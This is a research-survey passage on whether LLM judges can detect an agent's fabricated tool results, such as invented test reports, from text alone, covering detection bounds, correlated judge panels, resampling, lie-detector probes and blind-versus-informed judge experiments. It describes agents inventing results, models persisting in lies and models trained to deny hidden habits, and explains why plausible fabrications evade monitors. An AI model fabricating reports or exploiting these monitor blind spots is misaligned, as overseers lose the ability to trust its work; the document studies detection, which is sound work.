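A panel of judges has the same limit, because judges that read the same report can't make independent errors about where it came from. The usual argument for panels assumes independent errors: if each judge is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large panel will almost always be right. But if an invented report is word for word what a real run would have produced, every judge reads the same misleading text.

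Suppose nine judges each flag "all passed" with probability 0.6 and "some failed" with probability 0.1, and their random choices are independent. In the test-suite example, one such judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.545. A majority vote of the nine reaches about 0.566, because voting averages out the randomness in each judge's behaviour. Adding more judges brings the figure closer to 0.59 but never above it, because at that limit the panel flags every "all passed" report and no others.

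Actual judges also share habits, which makes panels less useful still. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the ten worth roughly 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the high-accuracy frontier judges they tested, even when the judges came from different providers. These correlations come from several kinds of shared error, and missing evidence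 need not be the main one.

Adding reports, unlike adding judges, can raise the ceiling on a judge's accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when independent texts all come from one of two sources, the distance between the two possible distributions of the whole set approaches 1 as the set grows. Say a developer has ten reports from one agent and knows that the agent either ran the tests every time or never did. An agent that invents its results will report "all passed" ten times out of ten with probability 0.82, compared with 0.11 for an agent that runs the tests. A judge that flags the agent only when all ten reports say "all passed" has a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, up from 0.59 for a single report.

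This works much less well for an agent that fabricates occasionally. An agent that invents 5% of its reports will report "all passed" 80.9% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that always runs the tests. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, and here the distance is less than one percentage point. Even with 2,000 reports, sampling error would be as large as the difference. If the developer did eventually detect the difference, they would learn about the agent's overall rate but still wouldn't know which reports to distrust.

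### "Cannot in principle" and "does not in these tests"

The bound applies to the best possible judge, but an experiment tests only particular judges. Ignoring sampling error, if a blind judge has a balanced accuracy of $b$, the total variation distance is at least $2b - 1$. A score of 0.80, for example, would show that the distance is at least 0.60 and that the second premise fails for that set of texts. A score of 0.55 shows only that the distance is at least 0.10. The true distance could be 0.10, in which case no judge can do better, or 0.90, in which case this judge is bad at the task.

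Experiments with blind judges can therefore refute the second premise for a particular task, but not prove it. Kumar and colleagues found that three judges with very different prices scored within 0.022 of one another when the source documents were withheld, but they call this a plateau over a narrow range of judges rather than a bound on what a blind judge can achieve.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) describe a case where detection was poor although the evidence was available. They had Codex write programs to play Seaquest, a submarine arcade game, along with checks to detect when a program's assumptions stopped holding. They then changed the game's rules so that the programs began to fail. The checks missed 52% of these failures. A simple rule applied to the same records, which raised an alarm when the count of successes fell below half its normal average,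 missed 7%. It also raised fewer false alarms on programs that still worked (11% against 23%).

In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would return to repair a program only if its checks detected a failure. On new programs, the share of failures the checks missed fell from 69% to 6%. The instructions helped this much because the records contained signs of failure that the original checks had not used.

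Cao and colleagues state the same inequality for their monitors, with the detection rate at most the false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance. They stress that it covers everything supplied to the monitor, including any reference records. The ceiling on each check's detection rate depends on which part of the record it reads, and reading more can raise it. A judge that sees only the test report is in a worse position. Rewriting its instructions can make it read more carefully, but a plausible fabrication contains nothing that closer reading would reveal.

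### Judges as regulators

Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control. W. Ross Ashby classified regulators by where they get their information. An error-controlled regulator senses only the deviation, after it has happened. For example, a thermostat that measures room temperature turns on the heating only once the room has cooled. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself, such as cold air outside, and can respond before the room changes. Ashby argued that error-controlled regulation can only be partial, whereas cause-controlled regulation could in principle be perfect.

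Kumar and colleagues classify a blind judge as error-controlled because it can detect that an answer reads oddly but not what went wrong. An informed judge is closer to a cause-controlled regulator.

They add a condition based on a theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. The 1970 abstract claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share the same structure. The version Kumar and colleagues use is more modest. A regulator may treat two situations as the same only if it never needs to respond to them differently. In their notation, $w$ is everything an output should agree with, $y$ is the output, and $a(y,w)$ is whether the output is acceptable. A judge works from some representation $h(w)$ of the situation, and the representation is adequate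 when

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \text{ for every } y.$$

Let $w$ be the situation in which the tests ran and passed, and $w'$ the one in which nothing ran. The sentence about 212 passing tests is acceptable in $w$ and a fabrication in $w'$. The blind judge's representation is the same for both, so the condition fails. The condition is very close to Janssen's definition of answerability, which also rules out a single input that requires two different answers, so the regulator account adds little independent support for the conclusion. It does explain why a judge can discard most of a source or log as long as it keeps the distinctions that affect the verdict.

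Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem has limits as a theory of judging, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge several of them. The theorem concerns regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, which means making it as predictable as possible. An outcome can be predictable and still bad, as when a heating system holds a room at exactly 5 °C. Kumar and colleagues also report that Richens and colleagues, who proved a separate result about agents and models of their environment in 2025, reject Conant and Ashby's reading of the theorem. Richens and colleagues think it shows only that an entropy-minimising agent follows a deterministic policy, meaning one without random choices.

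Janssen adds that the theorem applies only to a supervisor that can affect what happens next. A judge that sends faulty work back to the agent meets this condition, but one that grades finished runs for a benchmark does not. The total variation bound applies to both, because it concerns only how texts relate to verdicts.

The regulator account's numerical predictions also did poorly. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, including four that used measures such as entropy to predict results on individual items. Those four required rank correlations of at least +0.15 to +0.30, but the observed correlations were between −0.10 and +0.02, partly because most questions had the highest possible score on the entropy measure. The predictions that held were mostly qualitative, such as the gap between blind and informed judges, and Kumar and colleagues credit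 those findings to their measurements rather than to the theory.

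## What a judge can still detect from the text alone

The argument's second premise is that plausible fabrications and real results produce nearly the same texts. The best objection is that few fabrications are plausible in this sense, because a tool's output is hard to invent. A real test report depends on the code, the machine and the test program. An agent that invents one has to guess what they would produce, and each detail it adds is another chance to get something wrong. Suppose each invented detail has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake that a careful reader would notice. A report with 20 invented details would then have a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a blind judge could do quite well.

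The objection is much weaker for short reports. "All 212 tests passed" contains one invented number, and the agent doesn't have to add more. A blind judge's performance therefore depends on how much detail the report contains and what kinds of mistakes are in it.

### Four kinds of clue

A judge can detect a claimed result that conflicts with common knowledge, such as a search that supposedly returned Sydney as the capital of Australia. But a judge knows best the facts that appear often in its training data, and a generator trained on similar data rarely gets those wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large models seldom make mistakes about often-mentioned facts such as Einstein's birthday. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the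 correct date is in autumn. A judge that had never read about Kalai couldn't tell that any of these dates was wrong, just as it can't know the result of today's test run.

A judge can detect an internal contradiction without outside knowledge. If a report claims 212 tests, with 205 passes and 9 failures, the judge can add the results and get 214. Even the model that wrote the mistake may notice it on a second reading. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared what ten models generated with how they evaluated it, in 3,951 instances. In one, Gemini 2.5 described a six-yard line with a list of attributes, but when asked to evaluate the description, it judged that the example did not have them all. Such a disagreement doesn't show which of the two answers is right. Many factual falsehoods also contain no internal contradiction, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026)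 points out. Longer reports give a judge more to cross-check, but a report with a single number can hardly contradict itself.

A judge that knows the tool can use implausible values and formats as clues. For example, a test program that times its runs to the hundredth of a second would not print "about two minutes". But models are good at getting the general form right. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that models instructed to lie about who developed Windows 95 named a company rather than, say, a football team.

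In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran an experiment in which the form of an answer gave no sign that it was false. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the classifier's output for a different input. The reported class is always wrong for the query, but it is a genuine output of the right program. A detector that saw only the query and the reported class scored about 0.50 on the area under the ROC curve, which is chance, regardless of its size or how much data it had. To do better, it would have needed to learn the classifier itself. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding its internal activations raised it by about another 0.11. This is an extreme case, because neither of the two possible answers can look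 odd, but a judge faces much the same problem with an invented temperature that is within the normal range for the season.

The last clue is style, meaning any habit of wording more common in false reports than in true ones. Goyal and colleagues found evidence of such habits in transcripts where four language models judged whether a statement was true, after being told either to answer honestly or to deceive. They gave a small neural network compressed counts of the word fragments in each question and reply, but not the instructions. On statements it had not trained on, the network's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's replies to 0.91 for Gemma's. A network of this size can't store many facts, so it presumably relied on wording. But Goyal and colleagues suspect that their detectors partly learned traces of the instruction to lie, and an agent that invents a test result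 has usually had no such instruction. Style is also harder to detect in a one-sentence report, which contains very little of it.

### Asking the generator again

Some methods collect several answers to the same question and compare them. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, rests on the idea that a model gives much the same answer each time when it knows a fact, and a different one each time when it is guessing. Semantic entropy, from the same year, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. In its simplest form it is

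$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a more direct comparison. It samples $K = 5$ answers, breaks answer $j$ into a set of separate claims $S_j$, and subtracts the average overlap between pairs from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \frac{|S_j \cap S_k|}{|S_j \cup S_k|}.$$

Suppose the five answers to "How many tests passed?" are 212, 212, 212, 198 and 240. Seven of the ten pairs disagree, so the score is 0.7, and the semantic entropy is about 1.37 bits. Five identical answers would score 0 on both measures. Developers can also use resampling to decide when a model should withhold an answer. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a model withholds its answer unless at least half of the additional samples support it.

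But agreement between samples doesn't show that a claim is true, because a model that learned a falsehood from its training data may repeat it in every sample. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude from their experiments that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes SAC3, a method that tries to get around this problem by rephrasing the question and also putting it to other models.

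Tool results pose a further difficulty, because a model can't produce a real one from memory either. Suppose the weather service returned 31 °C for Mumbai. If the model has to answer again without the service, it might say 28, 33 and 30, and a consistency check would flag the true report. If each new sample can call the service, an honest agent will keep reporting 31 as long as the temperature stays the same, while an agent that invents its readings may not. That comparison can work, but it is an independent re-run that collects new measurements, so it no longer relies on the text alone.

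Resampling also fails when the invented result is the obvious one. In the earlier example, agents that invent a test run report "all passed" 98% of the time. Five independently invented reports would all read "all passed" with probability 0.90, and a consistency check would then find no disagreement.

### Why an agent repeats a result it invented

Resampling also works better before the number enters the conversation. A language model computes the probability of each next word from the text before it. If the model is guessing, it might give 212 a probability of a few percent before the number appears anywhere. Once the conversation contains "212 tests passed", the agent will probably repeat 212 every time it is asked, because later mentions of a figure in ordinary text nearly always match the first. It would do the same if the number had come from a tool, so resampling at this point does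 little to distinguish a fabricated number from a real one.

The agent could in principle detect that the test run is missing, because its context normally includes earlier tool results, labeled as such. A blind judge that resamples the answer cannot detect whether the agent checked. If the harness has condensed the conversation, the agent may not be able to either.

Questioning the agent about its claim has a similar weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-up exchanges without instructions to do so, and in more than 90% when the original prompt had it think the lie through. Current models, which are several generations newer, may confess more readily, but a judge still can't treat a confident second answer as confirmation.

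### Follow-up questions and lie detectors

Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its claim. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" They asked the model each question right after the suspected lie, resetting the conversation to that point every time, and gave the pattern of answers to a simple statistical classifier. The classifier was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, yet it also worked on other models and on lies told to make a sale. Even questions without a sensible answer were informative. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the method carries over so well.

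Their definition of a lie covers only wrong answers to questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions, so it excludes honest mistakes. A fabricated tool result may be neither a lie in this sense nor an honest mistake, because the agent has no correct test result to conceal but may have some internal sign that it ran nothing. In Gurram's 462 runs where the model wrote a call and its answer together, the log contained no such sign.

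Cooney and colleagues tested this method and three others on 31 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For one set of lies, they asked each model trivia questions it could answer, with a prompt that induced it either to lie or to be honest. For another, they trained 13 models to have a hidden habit, mention it in their private reasoning and deny it when asked. One of these habits was inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety. The detector had to catch the model's denial of the habit, not the invented citations.

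| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy on induced lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5.5 Pro) | The transcript, with private reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes/no probabilities on 50 questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

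Both columns concern the same two underlying models. The judge did best, but Cooney and colleagues warn that its 0.82 is partly an artefact of how they selected the cases. They used the private reasoning to verify that the trained models held the beliefs they denied, so the remaining cases were ones where a judge could find the belief by reading.

The per-model results give a rough idea of how the judge performs without that reasoning. Four of the older models, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Gemma 2 and 3, don't normally write out private reasoning before they answer. On induced lies from these four, the judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, whereas it was at least 0.85 on all but one of the others. GPT-5.5 Pro presumably knew most of the trivia answers and could see that a reply was wrong. Its instructions, however, told it not to count sincere errors as lies, and the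 reply alone rarely shows whether an error is sincere. (Cooney and colleagues also fixed the cut-off in advance at 8 out of 10, and a lower one might have scored better.)

Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes several situations in which the transcript alone does not show whether the model is lying. In one, a user mentions a harmful purpose and the model falsely claims not to know the answer. "I don't know" reads the same whether or not it is true. According to Goyal and colleagues, Liars' Bench showed that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially those that the transcript alone does not reveal.

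Using their own transcripts from this dataset, Goyal and colleagues found that detectors with full access to a model's activations did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on. Their area under the ROC curve averaged 0.99 on the type used in training and 0.67 on new types. They were at chance, with 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, when the lie consisted of picking a wrong option in a multiple-choice question with a harmful framing. Labeling errors may explain some of that result. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on the Llama transcripts of this type and disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

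### Two theorems about recognising falsehoods

Two theoretical papers are relevant to how hard it is to recognise a false statement. Kalai and colleagues relate this difficulty to how often a model generates false statements. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training data follow an error-free distribution $p$. They study a base model, which has been trained only to imitate a large body of text and which gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$.

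Such a model can also serve as a judge, by accepting $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements, drawn from $p$, and errors, drawn uniformly from $E$. If it misclassifies a share $m$ of the mix, the model's own error rate must satisfy

$$\hat p(E) \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of statements the judge accepts. The quantity $\delta$ measures how miscalibrated the model is, and ordinary training on text tends to make it small.

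Twice the misclassified share is $p(V \setminus A)$, for valid statements that the judge rejects, plus $|E \cap A|/|E|$, for errors that it accepts. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. The first term equals $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $1 - \hat p(A) + \delta$. Here $1 - \hat p(A)$ is the model's probability of producing a rejected statement, and valid statements contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to it. Adding the bounds on the two terms gives the overall bound.

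Birthdays illustrate the bound. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and nothing about a person's name helps a model recognise the right date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training could teach it to say "I don't know", but they argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they reviewed gave no credit for that answer. They add that a language model used as a grader may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

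The inequality applies to one particular judge, built from the generator's own probabilities, and doesn't limit a judge with more information. The theorem also requires each statement to be permanently either valid or an error, but "All 212 tests passed" can be true after one run and false after another. A version of the theorem that includes prompts avoids this problem if the prompt contains the log, but then the judge can see the evidence. If the prompt omits the log, the same prompt and reply can be valid one day and an error the next, which the theorem doesn't cover.

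Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can learn to recognise falsehoods from true examples alone. In their setup, the detector has a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by a set of true statements, and one of them is real. It receives the real world's true statements one by one and can check whether the language model would output any given statement. After each step, it judges whether everything the language model can output is true. It succeeds if all its judgements are correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from the true examples. Most lists don't meet this condition.

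True examples can fail because they never rule out a larger world. Let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 upwards. In one candidate world all of them are true, and in each of the others only those up to some limit are. The language model can output any number. An opponent shows the detector the number 1 again and again until it guesses that the model produces falsehoods, which it must do eventually in case only 1 is true. The opponent then adds 2 and waits for the same guess, then adds 3, and so on. Every number appears in the end, so all of them are true, yet the detector has wrongly accused the model infinitely many times. (Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number. A detector can in fact solve that one, because the smallest number it has seen eventually identifies the world.)

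If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the problem no longer arises for any countable list. The detector only has to flag the model once it finds one of these statements among the model's possible outputs.

Both results assume unlimited time, perfect labels and no prompts, and both concern a verdict on everything a model could output, not on a single report. The negative result therefore doesn't show that a blind judge must fail on a given report. The positive result also doesn't mean that a developer could fix a blind judge by giving it reports labelled as true or fabricated, because "All 212 tests passed" would appear under both labels. The judge could learn from these examples how often each kind of report is invented, but the total variation bound holds even for a judge that knows these rates exactly.

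### Fifty reports from one agent

Pooling ten reports from one agent raised the balanced accuracy in the test-suite example to about 0.86, and a larger sample raises it further. A developer could collect 50 independent reports from one agent and flag the agent if four or fewer mention a failure. With the same rates of "all passed", 80% after a real run and 98% after an invented one, the binomial distribution gives the following results.

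| Agent | Share of its reports that mention a failure | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests every time | 20% | 1.8% |
| Invents every report | 2% | 99.7% |
| Invents one report in twenty | 19.1% | 2.6% |

The rule distinguishes the agent that always runs the tests from the one that never does with a balanced accuracy of 0.99. The judge achieves this just by counting, which takes no skill at reading.

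The same rule is nearly useless against an agent that invents one report in twenty. It flags that agent 2.6% of the time and an honest one 1.8% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.504. Moving the cut-off raises this to about 0.53 at best.

To set the cut-off for counting failures, the developer also needs the true pass rate, which has to come from logged runs. If the project matures and the pass rate for honest runs rises to 95%, an honest agent will have about a 90% chance of having four or fewer failures in 50 reports, and the rule will flag it.

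## The same judge tested with and without the source material

Experimenters can measure what evidence adds by comparing a judge that cannot see it with one that can. Most of these experiments use summaries and answers that a system wrote from documents, because human annotators have already marked the errors in large collections of them. The source document is the evidence for these judges, as a log would be for a judge of test reports.

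### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In two experiments from 2024, judges saw only fragments of the source. Both tested debate, a method in which a weak judge supervises stronger models by reading their arguments against each other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if its words appeared in the text. Without a debate, language models chose correctly 48% of the time, which is about chance, and people 60% of the time. With a debate to read, language models chose correctly 76% of the time and people 88%.

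A debater can choose which verified passage to quote but can't invent one, so these judges had some of the evidence. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the quotations and how much from the arguments around them.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate helped judges most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Kumar and colleagues consider these two experiments the closest precedents for their own, because both also included judges that could read the article.

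### Three judges on the same claims

Kumar and colleagues ran their comparison in 2026 on seven public datasets. The blind and informed prompts both included a rubric naming the kinds of error to look for, so the blind judge had more guidance than a judge asked only whether an answer is good.

The cleanest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Kumar and colleagues drew 100 claims from each dataset, half of them supported, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge all 1,100 with and without the document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, the more capable Opus had almost no advantage over Gemini Flash, although it costs 10 to 17 times as much.

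The blind scores are above 0.5, so the wording of these claims contains some clues. By the total variation bound, a balanced accuracy of 0.587 means that the distance between supported and unsupported claims is at least 0.17. With the document, Gemini's false alarm rate on supported claims fell from 43% to 15%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795. These figures imply that its detection rate rose from about 58% to 74%.

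The same three judges also read answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which assistants wrote from supplied material such as retrieved passages. The question about the cost of adding a second floor comes from this dataset. The sample had 250 answers with 384 marked errors and 50 answers without errors. The judges had to quote the faulty text, and the dataset's scoring method compared the quoted characters with the marked ones.

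| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus without the source scored well below Gemini Flash with it. Among judges that had the source, the choice of judge still mattered a good deal, and Opus gained nearly twice as much from the source as Gemini did. On LLM-AggreFact, the choice mattered little, and judges with the source scored within 0.020 of one another. When the judges lacked the source, adding the user's question to the prompt changed F1 by less than 0.02 for every judge.

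These F1 scores are low partly because the judges flagged so much. Blind judges marked 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25–57% for informed judges. The counting method probably made this worse. On free-text tasks, the main judge read each output three times, and Kumar and colleagues kept every complaint from all three readings. They note that this adds more false alarms for the blind judge than for the informed one, but did not measure the difference.

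It is less certain that the source helps a judge find more errors on RAGTruth. In a larger sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 65% without the source and 91% with it when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error. Under a stricter method, which required the quoted text to overlap with the marked text, Gemini found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The strict method gives a judge credit for quoting a faulty passage even if it complains about something else in it, and blind judges quote a lot of text. A second language model agreed with more than 90% of the small model's decisions on RAGTruth, but no person has checked them. The results from LLM-AggreFact and the F1 scores in the table don't depend on which method is used.

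### Blindness as false alarms

A judge without the source can miss errors, as it did with the second-floor answer, but it can also flag nearly everything. The second problem appeared on FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with a label for each sentence. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 320 sentences with errors and 312 without, and varied the supporting material.

| Material besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
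|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The 95% follows from the other two figures in its row. Giving the judge the article slightly lowered its detection rate, and the whole improvement came from flagging fewer sentences that had no errors. A developer who counted only the errors caught would have preferred the judge without the article. These figures use lenient matching, but an earlier run with strict matching gave almost the same balanced accuracies, 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

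A sentence in a news summary typically contains names, dates and amounts, and a judge told to look for errors can't confirm any of them without the source. If it treats unconfirmed details as suspicious, it will raise false alarms by flagging correct sentences along with faulty ones. A judge of test reports could likewise flag "all 212 tests passed" every time because it has no proof.

The source doesn't always help much. On HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct and invented responses, showing the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. The uncertainty ranges for both gains include zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge had the evidence but couldn't use it at that length.

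### Errors that only the source reveals

Kumar and colleagues gave the blind judge on RAGTruth a detector for contradictions within an answer. The share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, and false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The detector made the judge more selective, but it missed many errors because most of the marked errors contradict the source, not another part of the answer. For example, if an assistant misreads a price and then uses the wrong price throughout, its answer is still consistent.

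To test whether any extra document would help, they gave the judge the source for a different item of the same task and length.

| Document supplied | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong document, the judge found more errors because it flagged more text overall. A correct statement about one topic has no support in a document about another, so the judge could treat almost any sentence as unsupported. The wrong document also makes models less accurate when they write answers. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly without any material, but only 20% with material from another question.

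Burying the true source among ten irrelevant documents hurt the judge's performance much less, and it still found 87% of the errors. The judge also did nearly as well when it received only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% with the full text, and raised slightly more false alarms. Someone still has to find those three sentences, which is harder if the system under review controls the selection. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer and barely affected detection.

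In the same set of experiments, the source accounted for the language-model judge's whole 32-percentage-point gain in errors found, while clearer instructions, given as a list of requirements, did the most to reduce its false alarms. Kumar and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the data, and the broader prediction they had written beforehand failed.

A small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another can also make good use of the source. Its combined outputs caught 93% of the RAGTruth errors, compared with 92% for the language model that saw the source, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On the HaluEval summaries, however, the same method was close to chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

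If missing evidence is the problem, the source should help more with errors that the answer doesn't reveal, such as an invented price, than with visible ones, such as a grammatical mistake. Before scoring the judges, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of annotated error by where the evidence for the error lies. Giving judges the source lowered the share of errors they found by an average of 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text, and raised it by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside. The rank correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain from the source was 0.646.

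That correlation depends partly on two sets of translations, from English into German and Russian, where showing the judge the source reduced detection by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues think the source made the judge focus on whether the meaning had carried over and pay less attention to faults in the translated text. Without these two sets, the correlation is 0.578, below the 0.6 they had set as their threshold for success.

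### Why a reference answer is not a source

Many developers already have a correct answer for each test question, but giving the judge such an answer in place of the source did not help on FRANK. A judge with a human-written reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, slightly below the blind judge's 0.565. Giving the judge both the reference and the article was worse than giving it the article alone, because false alarms rose from 31% to 70%. Repeated runs gave nearly the same results.

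Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports a factory fire, its cause and the number of workers evacuated. The reference mentions the fire and its cause. A second summary mentions the fire and the evacuation, and a judge that compares the two summaries will find no support for the evacuation, although the article describes it. When the judge has both the reference and the article, it may rely on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. This reason is an interpretation, since Kumar and colleagues measured only the verdicts.

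Questions with a single right answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and answer alone, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The reference answer helped more partly because correct answers repeat it, so the judge has little reason to flag them. That doesn't apply to invented answers, and the judge detected 88% of those with the reference answer and 85% with the source knowledge.

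A judge may also compare answers with its own guess. Kumar and colleagues expected the blind judge to do worse on these pairs without the question, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the change.

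Test reports combine both situations, because the number of tests in a project has one correct value but the results can differ between runs. A judge given a reference report of a successful run could therefore flag an honest agent that reports three failures.

An incomplete record can mislead a judge in a similar way. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In 24 cases, the experimenters removed the replacement from an official-looking record, so that the record listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the documents alone. When they also had the record, Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught 9. With a warning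 that the record was incomplete, both models caught most of the outdated citations they had missed, but they also went back to wrongly flagging standards that were still valid.

### Revising work on a blind judge's advice

A judge's errors can spread when a system revises its output in response to them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. The model's first responses met 84% of the constraints. After one revision based on a blind judge's reports, this fell to 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. It rose to 88% with an informed judge's reports and to 87% when the model received only an instruction to revise, so the informed reports added very little. The blind judge in this test saw the response without the instruction, an unusually severe handicap. In a further test it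 saw the user's request but not the constraints, and the share met still fell by 8 percentage points. On HaluEval questions, where the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the source knowledge, correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after revision, but they also fell to 74% with only an instruction to revise.

### How far to rely on these results

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* lists three authors, all affiliated with the company Hosho. They kept their written predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that the predictions came before the runs. They had also seen some of the results before writing the predictions, including an early version of the FRANK comparison. Of the 81 testable clauses in the predictions that they ran, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the experiments on the form and amount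 of evidence are single runs with one judge.

The gap between blind and informed judges is better supported than the other findings. It appears in all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, with judges from two companies, and the labels come from people who had no part in the experiment. The datasets are public, so another team could repeat the comparison, although the prompts are available only on request.

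### Judging plans for tool calls

The agent benchmark *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that judges do fairly well without evidence and that evidence can even make them do worse. It compared six judges with a program that scores tool calls. The paper reports that on hard items, without what the benchmark calls ground truth, the judges agreed with the program 77–82% of the time, regardless of the judge's size. With the ground truth, average agreement across all difficulty levels fell by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

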